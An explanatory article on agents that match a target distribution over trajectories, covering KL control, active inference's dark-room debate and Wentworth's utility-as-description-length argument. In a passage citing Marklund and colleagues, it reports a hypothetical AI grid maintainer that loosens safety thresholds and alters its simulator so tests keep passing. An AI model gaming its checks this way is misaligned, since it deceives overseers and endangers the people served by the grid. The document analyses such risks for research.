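# How agents that match a target distribution over trajectories are pushed to reshape the world

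## Goals written as a distribution over whole histories

An agent's goal is usually expressed as a number, either a reward to maximize or a cost to minimize. ("Agent" in this literature means anything that observes and acts, from a heating controller to an animal.) Control theorists have also expressed goals as probability distributions. The designer lists the ways events could unfold, assigns a probability to each, and gives the agent the task of making events unfold with those probabilities. The idea has since spread to theoretical neuroscience and to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards by trial and error.

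A target distribution over whole histories covers what the world does as well as what the agent does, but the agent chooses only its own actions. If the world behaves differently from the target, the agent must either act on the world to reduce the mismatch or accept it, and researchers disagree about which to expect.

Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, describe this approach as the reverse of ordinary design. An engineer normally writes down a cost function and looks for behaviour that minimises it, which produces a distribution over histories as a by-product. Here the engineer starts with the distribution and looks for behaviour that matches it.

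### Trajectories and their two halves

A state is a description of the world at one moment, and an action is what the agent does at that moment. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The environment dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action. A trajectory is a whole history of states and actions.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, writes the probability of a trajectory as a product of these pieces. With s for states, a for actions, and a vertical bar for "given", it is

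p(trajectory) = p(s₁) × policy(a₁ | s₁) × dynamics(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × policy(a₂ | s₂) × dynamics(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

and so on to the end. The start state and the dynamics belong to the world, and only the policy factors belong to the agent. Multiplying them out for every possible trajectory gives the actual distribution. The target distribution is a second set of probabilities over the same trajectories, which the designer supplies.

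Suppose a household robot controls the heater in a draughty room. The room starts cold, and the robot turns the heater on with probability 0.9. An hour of heating warms the room with probability 0.8. Without heating, the room warms up with probability 0.1. Four trajectories are possible, and the designer wants one of them to happen nearly every time.

| Trajectory | Start × policy × dynamics | Actual | Target |
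|---|---|---|---|
| cold, heater on, warm | 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| cold, heater on, cold | 1 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| cold, heater off, warm | 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| cold, heater off, cold | 1 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

### How far the actual distribution is from the target

The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is easier to understand after defining surprise and entropy. The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability that some model gives it, so a certain outcome has zero surprise and a rare one has a lot. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprise of its outcomes under that same distribution. It measures how spread out the distribution is and is zero when the outcome is certain.

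The KL divergence from the actual distribution to the target is the average, over what actually happens, of the log of the actual probability minus the log of the target probability:

KL(actual ‖ target) = average of [ln actual − ln target]

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. For the robot in the table it comes to 0.50 nats. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, call this the "reverse" KL divergence and split it into two parts:

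KL(actual ‖ target) = expected negative log target − entropy of the actual distribution

A coin illustrates the split. The target is heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3, and the agent can bend the coin however it likes. Under the target, heads has a surprise of 0.36 nats and tails has a surprise of 1.20 nats.

| How often the coin lands heads | Expected negative log target | Entropy | KL divergence |
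|---|---|---|---|
| always | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 7 times in 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 5 times in 10 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| never | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

An agent that minimised only the expected negative log target would make the coin land heads every time, because heads is the target's most likely outcome. The entropy term favours a fair coin, and the two terms balance at exactly seven heads in ten. Hafner and colleagues summarise the whole expression as "optimize a function but don't be too confident."

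A matching agent makes outcomes occur as often as they do in the target, so it lets the coin fall tails three times in ten, whereas a maximising agent makes the target's most probable outcomes occur as often as possible, so it never lets the coin fall tails. Both agents work from the same target, and the entropy term accounts for the difference.

The forward KL divergence swaps the roles of the two distributions and takes its average over the target instead of over what actually happens. It puts the heavy penalty on failing to produce something that the target makes likely, whereas the reverse direction puts it on producing something that the target makes rare. (The labels are not stable across the literature: Bhole and colleagues attach "forward" to the quantity that Hafner and colleagues call "reverse".)

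### Turning a reward into a target, and a target into a reward

Goals stated as rewards and goals stated as distributions are closer than they look. To turn a reward into a target, give each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

target(trajectory) = exp(reward / α) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and α is a positive constant. Taking the logarithm recovers the reward, which is α times the log of the target probability, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

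Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, argue that the exponential follows from a few requirements on a measure of desirability. The measure must depend only on probability, take real values, and rise as probability rises. Gains must also add up, so that the gain from A and B together equals the gain from A plus the further gain from B once A holds. Probabilities of joint events multiply, and only the logarithm turns products into sums in the required way. Ortega and Braun start from a decision-maker whose choice probabilities reveal its preferences, but a designer who builds a target uses the same formula. *A conversion between utility and information* (2009) applies the rule to sequences. The reward for each step is the log of that step's probability given everything before it, and the exponential of the summed rewards is the probability of the whole sequence.

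The constant α acts like a temperature. For three trajectories with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the target probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67% at α = 1, and 30%, 33% and 37% at α = 10. At α = 0.1, the best trajectory has more than 99.99% of the probability. As α approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the best trajectory, and as α grows without limit, it spreads evenly over all of them. An agent that perfectly matched the target at α = 1 would therefore produce the worst of the three trajectories about one time in eleven, which few designers would intend when choosing those rewards.

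An ordinary reward maximiser is indifferent to this constant, since doubling every reward changes none of its choices. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, which johnswentworth published on the forum LessWrong in February 2021, uses that freedom. Any utility function corresponds to a family of probability models, one for each choice of scale, and maximising the utility is equivalent to minimising the expected length of the world's description in a code built for any of those models. The post describes a utility maximiser as "trying to make the world look like a particular model". Its central equation rearranges the split above, so that expected negative log target equals entropy plus KL divergence. A maximiser therefore makes the world both more like the model and more predictable. When the agent can't influence the entropy, only the first effect remains, and maximising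 and matching are equivalent. Otherwise they differ, as they do for the coin.

Levine's conversion defines the target by multiplying the exponential of total reward by the start-state probability and the environment's own dynamics. If the dynamics are deterministic, the dynamics factor only rules out physically impossible trajectories. Hafner and colleagues also consider targets made from the reward alone. Both kinds of target can use the same reward yet specify very different behavior for the world.

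### Where the idea came from

Bhole and colleagues trace density matching in control to Kárný's 1996 work. Optimal control problems have exact solutions in only a few special cases, so Kárný made the calculations easier by replacing the search for a minimum with an average over known distributions.

What researchers now call KL control had a similar motive. Todorov's 2006 conference paper, *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, penalized the controller by the KL divergence between the transitions it brings about and the passive dynamics, meaning the transitions that would occur without it. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, developed the scheme fully. His agent specifies the probabilities of the next state directly instead of choosing from a set of actions. It therefore has, in his words, "the power to reshape the dynamics in any way it wishes", subject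 to the KL penalty, but it cannot produce transitions that are impossible under the passive dynamics.

Todorov's example is also a coin, which is fair when left alone. Landing heads has a cost of 1, so leaving the coin alone has an expected cost of 0.5. Making it land tails every time removes that cost but adds a control cost of 0.69 nats. The total is lowest, at about 0.38, when the coin lands heads with probability 0.27. Setting up the problem this way makes the equation for the best long-run behaviour linear, so standard solvers can handle it.

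Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the entire cost for the same class of problems as one KL divergence over trajectories. The target probability of a trajectory is proportional to its probability under the uncontrolled dynamics times the exponential of minus its cost. For Todorov's coin, this gives heads a weight of 0.5 × 0.37 and tails a weight of 0.5, which normalise to 0.27 and 0.73. The solution generally spreads probability over several behaviours. For example, the optimal control for moving a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four positions gave equal probability to starting leftwards and starting rightwards.

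In these discrete problems, the controller sets the transition probabilities directly, so it can always match the normalised target exactly. Assuming this much control is generous, and Todorov's own version for continuous motion relaxes the assumption by letting control shift the distribution of next states but not change its shape.

*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) treats agent and environment as separate systems that exchange symbols. The agent produces actions, the environment produces observations, and coupling the two gives a single distribution over histories. The designer has an expert policy for every environment the agent might meet but does not know which one it will meet. Ortega and Braun look for the agent whose behaviour diverges least, on average, from that of the right expert, as measured by relative entropy (another name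 for KL divergence). They take the average under the expert, which makes this the forward KL divergence. The solution is a mixture of experts whose weights shift as evidence arrives. The agent updates its beliefs by the usual rule, except that it must not treat its own actions as evidence about the environment, because it produced them itself.

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience developed by Karl Friston and colleagues, uses similar mathematics. It holds that organisms perceive and act to keep surprise low under a model that also encodes their preferences. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) sets out the steps. Surprise is usually too hard to compute directly, so the organism minimises variational free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise. Perception lowers this bound by improving the organism's beliefs about the hidden causes of its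 observations. For planning, the theory represents goals as a desired distribution over observations, and the agent infers which actions would have been most probable if its goals had come about. The paper also criticises the standard planning objective for lacking a clear derivation. It proposes starting instead from the divergence between the future the agent expects and the future it desires, which brings active inference very close to the matching problem.

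Hafner and colleagues, including Ortega and Friston, combined these lines of work in a framework first published in 2020 and revised in 2022. It uses a single KL divergence over variables that include the agent's inputs, actions and internal representations. The target distribution is both the agent's model of the world and a statement of its preferences. The agent can therefore reduce the divergence through perception, which changes its beliefs to fit the world, or through action, which changes the world to fit its beliefs. They expect the agent to converge on a niche, a set of conditions that it can reach and maintain despite disturbances. They also say their agent differs from standard active inference in the way the coin illustrates, because it matches the model's distribution, while active inference maximises the probability of inputs under the model.

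The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. The framework can describe any system that has settled down, because one can always name the system's actual distribution as its target. Saying that an agent minimises a divergence therefore predicts nothing about its behaviour unless one also specifies the target and the world.

### The world's half

The heating robot's best policy turns the heater on about 98% of the time, but 0.42 nats of divergence from the target remain. The target puts 0.97 on "on, then warm" and 0.01 on "on, then cold", which implies that heating works 99 times in 100, but in this room it works only 80 times in 100. The robot can't fix this mismatch because it takes only one action. In a longer history, it could act earlier, for example by shutting a window, to reach states in which the heater works better. It would then change which of the world's probabilities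 apply without choosing those probabilities directly.

An agent can change only its policy, but the target distribution also covers how the world behaves. One prediction is that the agent will reshape its surroundings until they behave as the target specifies, so the robot would seal the windows and perhaps keep out the people who open them. Critics of active inference have suggested that such an agent would retreat to a "dark room", a place so uneventful that nothing there could surprise it. Others expect the agent to stop reshaping its surroundings once the match is good, because the divergence cannot fall below zero and there is little left to gain.

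## The view that a matching agent remakes its surroundings

The heating robot could not remove the last 0.42 nats of divergence. Over a longer history, an agent can act on the causes of such a mismatch, and the divergence falls when it succeeds. This gives a reason to expect a matching agent to remake its surroundings.

### Two gaps at every step

The probability of a trajectory is a product of policy factors and dynamics factors, in the target as well as in the actual distribution. Logarithms turn both products into sums, so the log of the actual probability minus the log of the target probability is a sum too, with a policy part and a dynamics part for each time step. Averaging over what actually happens gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

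KL(actual ‖ target) = sum over time steps of (policy gap + dynamics gap)

The policy gap is the KL divergence from the agent's action probabilities to the target's, averaged over the states the agent visits. The dynamics gap is the KL divergence from the world's next-state probabilities to the target's, averaged over the states and actions that occur. (The start state adds a term of its own, which is zero when both distributions start the same way.)

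The heating robot's 0.50 nats split into a policy gap of 0.08 and a dynamics gap of 0.42. Turning the heater on more often removes the first gap but barely changes the second.

At any given state and action, the agent has no influence on the dynamics gap. Once the heater is on in a draughty room, the room's own probabilities decide what comes next. But the agent does influence which states and actions enter the average. Each combination of state and action therefore has a fixed price in nats, which is higher the further the world departs from the target there, and the agent pays for the combinations it visits. (If the target contains the world's true dynamics, every price is zero. *Guided policy search*, a method for training robot controllers, relies on this: in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) the dynamics cancel and only policy gaps remain.)

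### A river that floods too often

An invented example gives a sense of the sizes involved. A river floods with probability 0.5 each year, and the target gives a flood a probability of 0.01, whatever the agent does. If the agent leaves the river alone, the dynamics gap for one year is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.99) = 1.956 − 0.342 = 1.61 nats

Sandbags that cut the risk to 0.1 reduce the gap to 0.144 nats. The gap is zero at a risk of 0.01 and grows again below that. By the chain rule, the gaps at each step add up, so the same mismatch produces a larger total gap over a longer history.

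| Yearly flood risk | Gap in one year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (river left alone) | 1.61 | 16.1 | 80.7 |
| 0.1 (sandbags) | 0.144 | 1.44 | 7.2 |
| 0.01 (as in the target) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures leave out the policy gap, which can hold the agent back. If the target makes sandbagging rare, an agent that sandbags every year departs from the target in its own behaviour. Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026), in *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, give the best compromise for a single step. Leaving out the additional costs that their formula allows for, it is

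probability of an action ∝ target probability of that action × exp(−dynamics gap after that action)

where ∝ means "proportional to". For the river, leaving out sandbags multiplies an action's weight by exp(−1.61), or 0.20, and laying them multiplies it by exp(−0.144), or 0.87. The result depends heavily on how often the target has the agent laying sandbags in the first place.

| Target probability of sandbagging | Agent's best probability | Total divergence per year |
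|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.22 |

In every row the agent sandbags more often than the target specifies, so the mismatch in the world does push it to intervene. In the first row, though, the push is too weak to make it intervene most of the time.

Shafiei and colleagues also allow for a designer who is unsure what the target's dynamics should be. Their agent considers every candidate within a fixed KL divergence of the designer's best guess and plans for the one the world matches worst. Even a river that exactly matched the best guess would then incur a positive penalty.

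### Planning ahead

Sandbags work in the year the agent lays them, but a levee takes longer, so the one-step formula assigns no value to starting one. Control theorists call the full, multi-step matching problem fully probabilistic design.

Ferrentino, Chiacchio and Russo (2021), in *Discrete fully probabilistic design*, solve this problem by working backwards. For each state the agent might be in before the final step, they find the action probabilities that minimise the remaining divergence, and they record that minimum. One step earlier, they minimise the sum of the policy gap, the dynamics gap and the expected value of the minimum recorded for the next state. Repeating the calculation back to the start gives the best policy for the whole history.

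An agent can have reason to start a levee because it takes expected future cost into account. Digging the foundations doesn't reduce this year's flood risk, but it makes later floods less likely, and the agent counts that improvement in favor of digging. The improvement counts for more when more years remain, so the time horizon helps determine whether the agent stops at sandbags or builds a dam.

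The gaps add in this way only under KL divergence. *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design* (Kungurtsev and Russo, 2026) replaces KL with the Tsallis divergence, a broader family that includes KL as a special case. In the rest of the family, the total also includes a term that multiplies the gaps together. A single backward pass then fails to give the solution, so Kungurtsev and Russo have to repeat the pass until the answer stops changing.

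### Leaving, compensating and rebuilding

An agent can lower the dynamics gap by moving to where the world already behaves as the target specifies, or by changing conditions until it does. Mathematically, both are moves to a different state, because a state describes the whole situation. For example, having a house on a hill and having one behind a levee are both states in which water rarely gets in.

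Whether the agent can match its target by leaving depends on what the target covers. Moving uphill is enough if the target is about water in the house, but not if it is about the river, which floods every other year wherever the agent lives. The prediction that the agent will remake its surroundings is therefore strongest for targets that describe a large part of the world and weakest for those that describe only what the agent encounters.

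Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for training an agent in a practice world, such as a simulator, for a task in a second world. The target distribution consists of high-reward trajectories under the second world's dynamics, and the agent minimises the KL divergence from its practice trajectories to that target. This objective accounts for the difference in dynamics by adding a correction to the reward for each transition, equal to the transition's log probability in the second world minus its log probability in the practice world.

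In the paper's illustration, the practice world lacks a wall that blocks the middle of the second world. During practice, the agent receives a large penalty for crossing the middle, so it learns to walk around it as if the wall were there. Even if it had bricks, it would have little reason to build the wall, because its detour already avoids every transition the wall would prevent.

An agent cannot escape some mismatches with its target by moving elsewhere. Ferrentino and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum, using a target made from recordings of a smaller, lighter one. By choosing how hard to push, the controller stabilised the heavy pendulum at the required position, imitating the light one. A policy carried over directly from one pendulum to the other failed because their physical parameters differed. The controller imposed the target on the world only in a modest sense,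 because it could not change the pendulum's weight and had to keep compensating for it.

*Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction* (2022) models agents that can make lasting changes to an environment as they learn its statistics. The environment switches at random between opposite configurations, and the divergence between an agent's behaviour and the environment measures how well the agent has adapted. Stabiliser agents make the environment switch less often the more closely they match it, so a good match helps preserve the conditions that made it possible. The model illustrates what an agent could gain by steadying its environment. But because this feedback is built into the equations, the model is weak evidence that an agent told only to match a target would discover the strategy.

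### Wentworth's argument about utility maximisers

All these targets came from a designer. John Wentworth's 2021 post, *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, extends the idea to agents that maximise expected utility but were never given a target. If he is right, every expected utility maximiser pushes the world towards a model.

He starts from efficient coding. Morse code keeps messages short on average by giving the common letter "e" a single dot and the rare "q" four symbols. In the same way, any probability model of the world has a best code, which gives probable states short descriptions and improbable states long ones. A state's description length is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is also its surprise under the model.

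Wentworth then considers building a house, an example from Alex Flint's essay on optimisation. Many starting arrangements of lumber lead to a finished house, and the builders still succeed if somebody moves the lumber ten feet to the left. A model on which there is probably a house yields a code with short descriptions for worlds with a house and long ones for worlds with only a pile of lumber. Building the house therefore shortens the description of the world. The builders don't need to believe this model, which is plainly false at the start. It serves as a utility function, specifying where the world is heading.

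The exponential rule that turns a reward into a target also turns a utility function into a model, with a positive multiplier on the utilities setting the scale. With made-up utilities of 3, 1 and 0 and a multiplier of one, the house looks like this:

| State of the site | Utility | Probability under the model | Description length (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| finished house | 3 | 0.844 | 0.17 |
| half-built house | 1 | 0.114 | 2.17 |
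| pile of lumber | 0 | 0.042 | 3.17 |

Each unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one nat, so maximising expected utility also minimises expected description length, provided the exponentials of the utilities have a finite sum.

Wentworth suspected that Karl Friston had already said all this, and a commenter, mattmacdermott, confirmed it in detail. Friston's planning objective has two terms. One is the expected description length under a model of the agent's preferences, and Friston often constructs that model by exponentiating a utility function. The other rewards gaining information and is absent from Wentworth's formula. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a tutorial that compares several approaches to control, notes that the principle behind active inference does not specify how to implement such a system.

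### What the equivalence leaves out

It is less certain that a shorter description means the world looks like the model, because expected description length (cross-entropy) includes both the world's entropy and its divergence from the model.

If the builders have complete control, the maximiser finishes the house every time, because that is the model's most probable state. Its expected description length is 0.17 nats. The outcome is certain, so the entropy is zero and the whole 0.17 nats is KL divergence. The resulting world varies less than it does under the model. The matching agent reaches a divergence of zero by leaving the house half-built 11% of the time and the lumber in a pile 4% of the time.

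An anonymous commenter on Wentworth's post objected that an optimiser with full control puts all the probability on the best state, so the two terms never reach a balance and "it's all about the entropy term". Wentworth replied that the divergence still determines which state the optimiser picks, and agreed that he had not meant to describe a balance. The commenter is therefore right about the mathematics, at least for anyone hoping to use the post to predict what a matching agent will do.

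The objection does not apply when the agent's choices cannot affect the entropy, and Wentworth suggests thermodynamics as a source of such cases. Hafner and colleagues also identify cases where the entropy of an agent's inputs is constant, which happens if the environment is deterministic or if its noise has the same size everywhere. The flooding river meets neither condition, since a river that floods half the time is much less predictable than one that floods once a century.

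Wentworth also describes a way to hold the entropy constant by adding variables. Suppose an agent chooses whether a coin or a die will determine some outcome. The die is more random, so the choice affects the entropy. The situation can be redescribed so that the coin toss and the die roll both always happen and are both part of the state of the world. The agent then chooses only which result to copy into the outcome, so the total entropy is the same either way. The enlarged model assigns equal probabilities to all values of the added variables, which amounts to ignoring them.

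Another commenter, Edouard Harris, wrote out a general version, and Wentworth confirmed that it was correct. The construction makes utility maximisation formally equal to minimising a KL divergence, but it doesn't change what the maximiser does. The builders still finish the house every time, and the added variables absorb the entropy that would otherwise distinguish them from a matching agent. The world comes to resemble the enlarged model as closely as possible, but it doesn't reproduce the original model, in which 11% of houses are half-built.

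Leon Lang later reviewed the post and noticed that its formula for the divergence also has the two distributions in the wrong order. The average has to be over what actually happens, as in the chain rule.

### Nats and the scale of the disturbance

A commenter called localdeity gave reasons to doubt that a large divergence predicts large changes to the surroundings. If a world takes 100 bits to describe, and someone dislikes a randomly chosen quarter of its states and likes the rest equally, specifying one of the liked states still takes 99.58 bits. Satisfying this person therefore hardly compresses the world.

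Wentworth considered that a strength of his measure, because preferences that most states satisfy are easy to meet, and meeting them rarely interferes with anyone else. But localdeity gave a second example, in which ten heavy rocks sit in a wall of cubby-holes with ten rows and ten columns. One person wants the rocks along the bottom row and another wants them along the top. Both goals single out one arrangement from the same set, so they count as equal in bits, but the second takes far more lifting. Wentworth answered that lifting uses energy that could have served other goals, so the difference would show up in a description of the wider world. Localdeity was not convinced and gave further cases in which the number of bits does not match the physical effort required.

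For the river, the objection means that 1.61 nats a year measures the agent's incentive to close the gap but doesn't measure what the agent would do to close it. One agent might open a sluice and another might move a village, and both would reduce the divergence by the same amount. Moving the village would be the worse solution only if the target specified something about the agent's actions or about the village.

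### Utilities with no upper limit

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different problem. Many familiar utility functions, such as pleasure minus pain or the number of paperclips, have no maximum, but an agent that minimises description length can't do better than zero bits. Minimising description length therefore didn't seem equivalent to maximising utility.

Rohin Shah replied that a higher achievable utility requires a bigger world, which takes more bits to describe before anyone has optimised it. If at most 10 paperclips could be built, optimisation might shrink the description from 100 bits to 1, whereas if 10^100 could be built, it might shrink it from 10^101 bits to 1. The bigger world has more room for improvement because its description starts out longer, while both descriptions end at the same length.

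Converting utilities to probabilities works for any finite world, however large, but Wentworth notes that it can fail when utilities are unbounded. Very negative utilities are harmless because their exponentials are close to zero. Very large positive ones can make the sum of the exponentials infinite, and then no constant will make the probabilities add up to one. His remedy is to cap the number of paperclips, do the conversion, and then let the cap rise without limit. Every description becomes infinitely long, but the infinite part is the same for all of them, so one state can still need two bits more than another.

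The remedy preserves the comparisons that a maximiser needs, but it leaves a matching agent without a final distribution for the world to resemble. With one unit of utility per paperclip and a multiplier of one, a large cap on the number of paperclips puts about 63% of the model's probability on the cap itself and 23% on one clip fewer. As the cap rises, the probability shifts to higher numbers, and the probability of any particular number of clips falls towards zero. By contrast, a proper target distribution defines a perfect match, even if the agent's circumstances prevent it from achieving one.

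### How far a capable maximiser would go

The equivalence matters because there are independent arguments that capable maximisers would transform their surroundings. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents whose reward depends only on outcomes. The reward is an imperfect proxy for what the designer wants, and the agents know their environment well enough to maximise that reward.

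Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. An agent that acts without any knowledge of its environment achieves little and does little harm. For example, a robot with random, untrained controls falls over and stays there. A very capable robot maximising a randomly chosen reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward, with results that could be far worse for the designer. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between those two levels. They prove that, under certain conditions, avoiding catastrophe through the reward alone requires the reward to contain a prohibitive amount of information about the designer's preferences. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount also avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

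In one illustration, an AI system maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded when outages fall and the software passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software keeps passing. Both measures improve, but the risk of a major blackout grows.

By Wentworth's conversion, such an agent is making the world resemble a model in which outages are rare and tests succeed. The theorem concerns maximisers, so it applies to matching agents only where the agent cannot control the entropy. Marklund and colleagues also contrast rewards for outcomes with objectives that judge the agent's actions directly, such as imitating what people do. A matching agent's target can include both, because its dynamics cover outcomes and its action probabilities cover actions. In the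 river example, a target that gave sandbagging a probability of 0.05 left the agent idle in four years out of five, despite a large gap in the dynamics. A grid target drawn from human operators' records would similarly put a large penalty, in nats, on loosening the safety thresholds if the operators had rarely done it.

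## The view that it retreats to a dark room, and the replies

An agent that lays sandbags every year keeps working because its target distribution describes a river. Critics of active inference argue that the theory instead predicts idleness. If organisms act to keep surprise low, as the theory holds, their easiest policy is to find a dark, silent room and stay there. Nothing in the room changes, so they could soon predict every sensation. But animals forage, play and explore, and most people would find a few days in such a room unbearable. The critics conclude that something other than keeping surprise low must drive behaviour.

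Karl Friston and his colleagues encountered this objection early. Their paper *Reinforcement learning or active inference*, quoted on the LessWrong page *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, describes friends who invariably respond that "I should just close my eyes or head for a dark room". Chris Thornton, an informatics researcher, then published several puzzles about the theory. Friston answered in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (2010) that prior expectations determine how an agent interprets ambiguous input. Much of the later debate is about where those expectations come from.

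Hunger in a dark room is predictable, so the need to eat doesn't by itself explain why an agent that minimizes surprise would leave. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes the philosopher Colin Klein on what he would predict while lying there with his eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". An occupant who expects to starve has no prediction error to correct. There are many reasons to leave the room, but defenders of the theory have to show that keeping surprise low is one of them.

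### Surprise depends on what the animal expects

In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Andy Clark) debate the problem in a written conversation.

Thornton opens by arguing that nobody can calculate surprise without first assigning probabilities, which depend on an interpretation of what is going on. If he arrives at a football match and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch, he can reduce his surprise by deciding that he is at an athletics meeting, but the scene surprised him only because he had expected football. Since surprise presupposes an interpretation, reducing surprise can't also explain where interpretations come from. Thornton thinks this leaves the theory with a dilemma. If agents have no interpretation and merely count how often each sensation occurs, the dark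 room is the best place for them. Letting agents have whatever interpretation they like solves that problem, but then the theory seems true by definition.

Friston replies that critics have confused the entropy of a creature's sensations with the average surprise of those sensations under the creature's own model. A dark room reduces the entropy to almost nothing, but according to the theory, organisms keep the average surprise low. An animal whose model predicts food, light and company finds a dark room surprising and leaves.

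The two quantities can be far apart. In a made-up example, each hour is either light or dark. A day animal's model gives light a probability of 0.95, and a cave animal's model gives darkness the same probability.

| Where the animal stays | Entropy of its sensations (nats) | Average surprise, day animal | Average surprise, cave animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| dark room | 0 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| outdoors, light 95% of the time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.85 |
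| room lit around the clock | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The dark room has the lowest possible entropy, but the day animal finds it fifteen times as surprising as the outdoors. The cave animal should stay where it is. Friston points out that some species have evolved to live in caves. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) gives the bat as an example of an animal that might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

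The last row of the table shows a limit to this reply. The day animal's surprise is lowest in a room where the light never goes off, so low surprise still favours monotony, provided it is the kind of monotony that the animal expects. (A matching agent would keep its 5% of darkness.)

Friston's distinction has satisfied many people in the field. Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, call the dark room "merely a misapprehension" about the meaning of surprise. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, among others, remains unconvinced. He repeats the objection in his most recent book, arguing that the room's limited appeal shows that perception and action serve purposes beyond reducing surprise. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of that name, answers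 with Friston's distinction and adds that a person who enters a dark room first turns on the light.

Clark sums up the dialogue by saying that the dark room does not attract creatures like us, which leaves open how we became such creatures. In *The Problems with Prediction* (2017), the philosopher Andrew Sims separates three remaining worries: whether the theory has empirical content when it covers all adaptive behaviour, whether anyone can specify the niche an animal seeks, and whether the theory explains exploration and the use of unexpected opportunities.

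### Whether any behaviour could count against the theory

To illustrate the worry about content, Thornton describes four robots that film football matches. Each minimises surprise but calculates probabilities in its own way. In the example, a blob of pink pixels appears in the corner of the picture.

- MIN1 attributes pixel colours to light falling on solid objects. It finds the blob mildly surprising and crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen its edge.
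- MIN2 relies on the statistics of the image itself, under which blobs are the least surprising thing there is. It does nothing.
- MIN3 expects neighbouring pixels to form a texture. It wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- MIN4 understands football and the world much as people do. It recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Thornton could extend the list indefinitely, and every robot on it would confirm the theory. Clark replies that natural selection, or something like it, would remove robots with unsuitable ways of measuring surprise. Friston adds that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a robot designer would select it. But a designer who selected only for low surprise might well pick MIN2, which expects blobs and never films anything useful. Selection would remove the unsuitable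 robots only if it favoured something besides low surprise, such as survival or good footage.

Friston accepts part of the charge. He says dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, and that "the tautology here is deliberate". He compares it to the circularity in natural selection, where organisms are here because they are fit and count as fit because they are here. Sims agrees that the cases are alike, and notes that almost nobody denies that natural selection describes a causal process. In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), by contrast, Klein argues that the free energy principle, the general theory behind active inference, may escape the dark room, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false. Physicists use frictionless planes in the same way, without treating them as the reason a particular cart rolls.

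Many defenders no longer present the principle as a hypothesis. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (2025) describes it as a "mathematical statement", and Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), call it a framework whose value lies in the testable hypotheses it generates. Sun and Firestone reply in a second paper, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), that one can still ask which mental phenomena the framework helps to explain.

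Sun and Firestone compare the dark-room debate to the dispute over behaviourism, in which B. F. Skinner tried to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. Noam Chomsky pointed to things people do without any reward, such as talking to themselves or imitating the sound of cars. Skinner answered that people find these activities self-reinforcing. Chomsky objected that this was either false or so flexible that it could cover any behaviour. Sun and Firestone see the same risk in the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will not stay in them.

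Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) insist in *Controlled Optimism* that the theory is testable. They argue that once a researcher has specified an organism's body, niche and initial expectations, everything else it does must follow from reducing prediction error over the long term. That would be a real test if the initial expectations came from physiology, but not if the researcher inferred them from the behaviour under study. Sun and Firestone complain that neither published reply describes a result that should lower confidence in the theory.

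The charge is much weaker against an engineered agent. Its designer specifies the target before the agent acts, so anyone can work out whether sitting in a corner would satisfy it and then check that prediction against what the agent does.

### Where an animal's expectations come from

The reply that a dark room is surprising depends on the animal having the right expectations. Listing them (food, light, company) would amount to specifying the animal's niche by hand. Sims instead looks for a source of these expectations.

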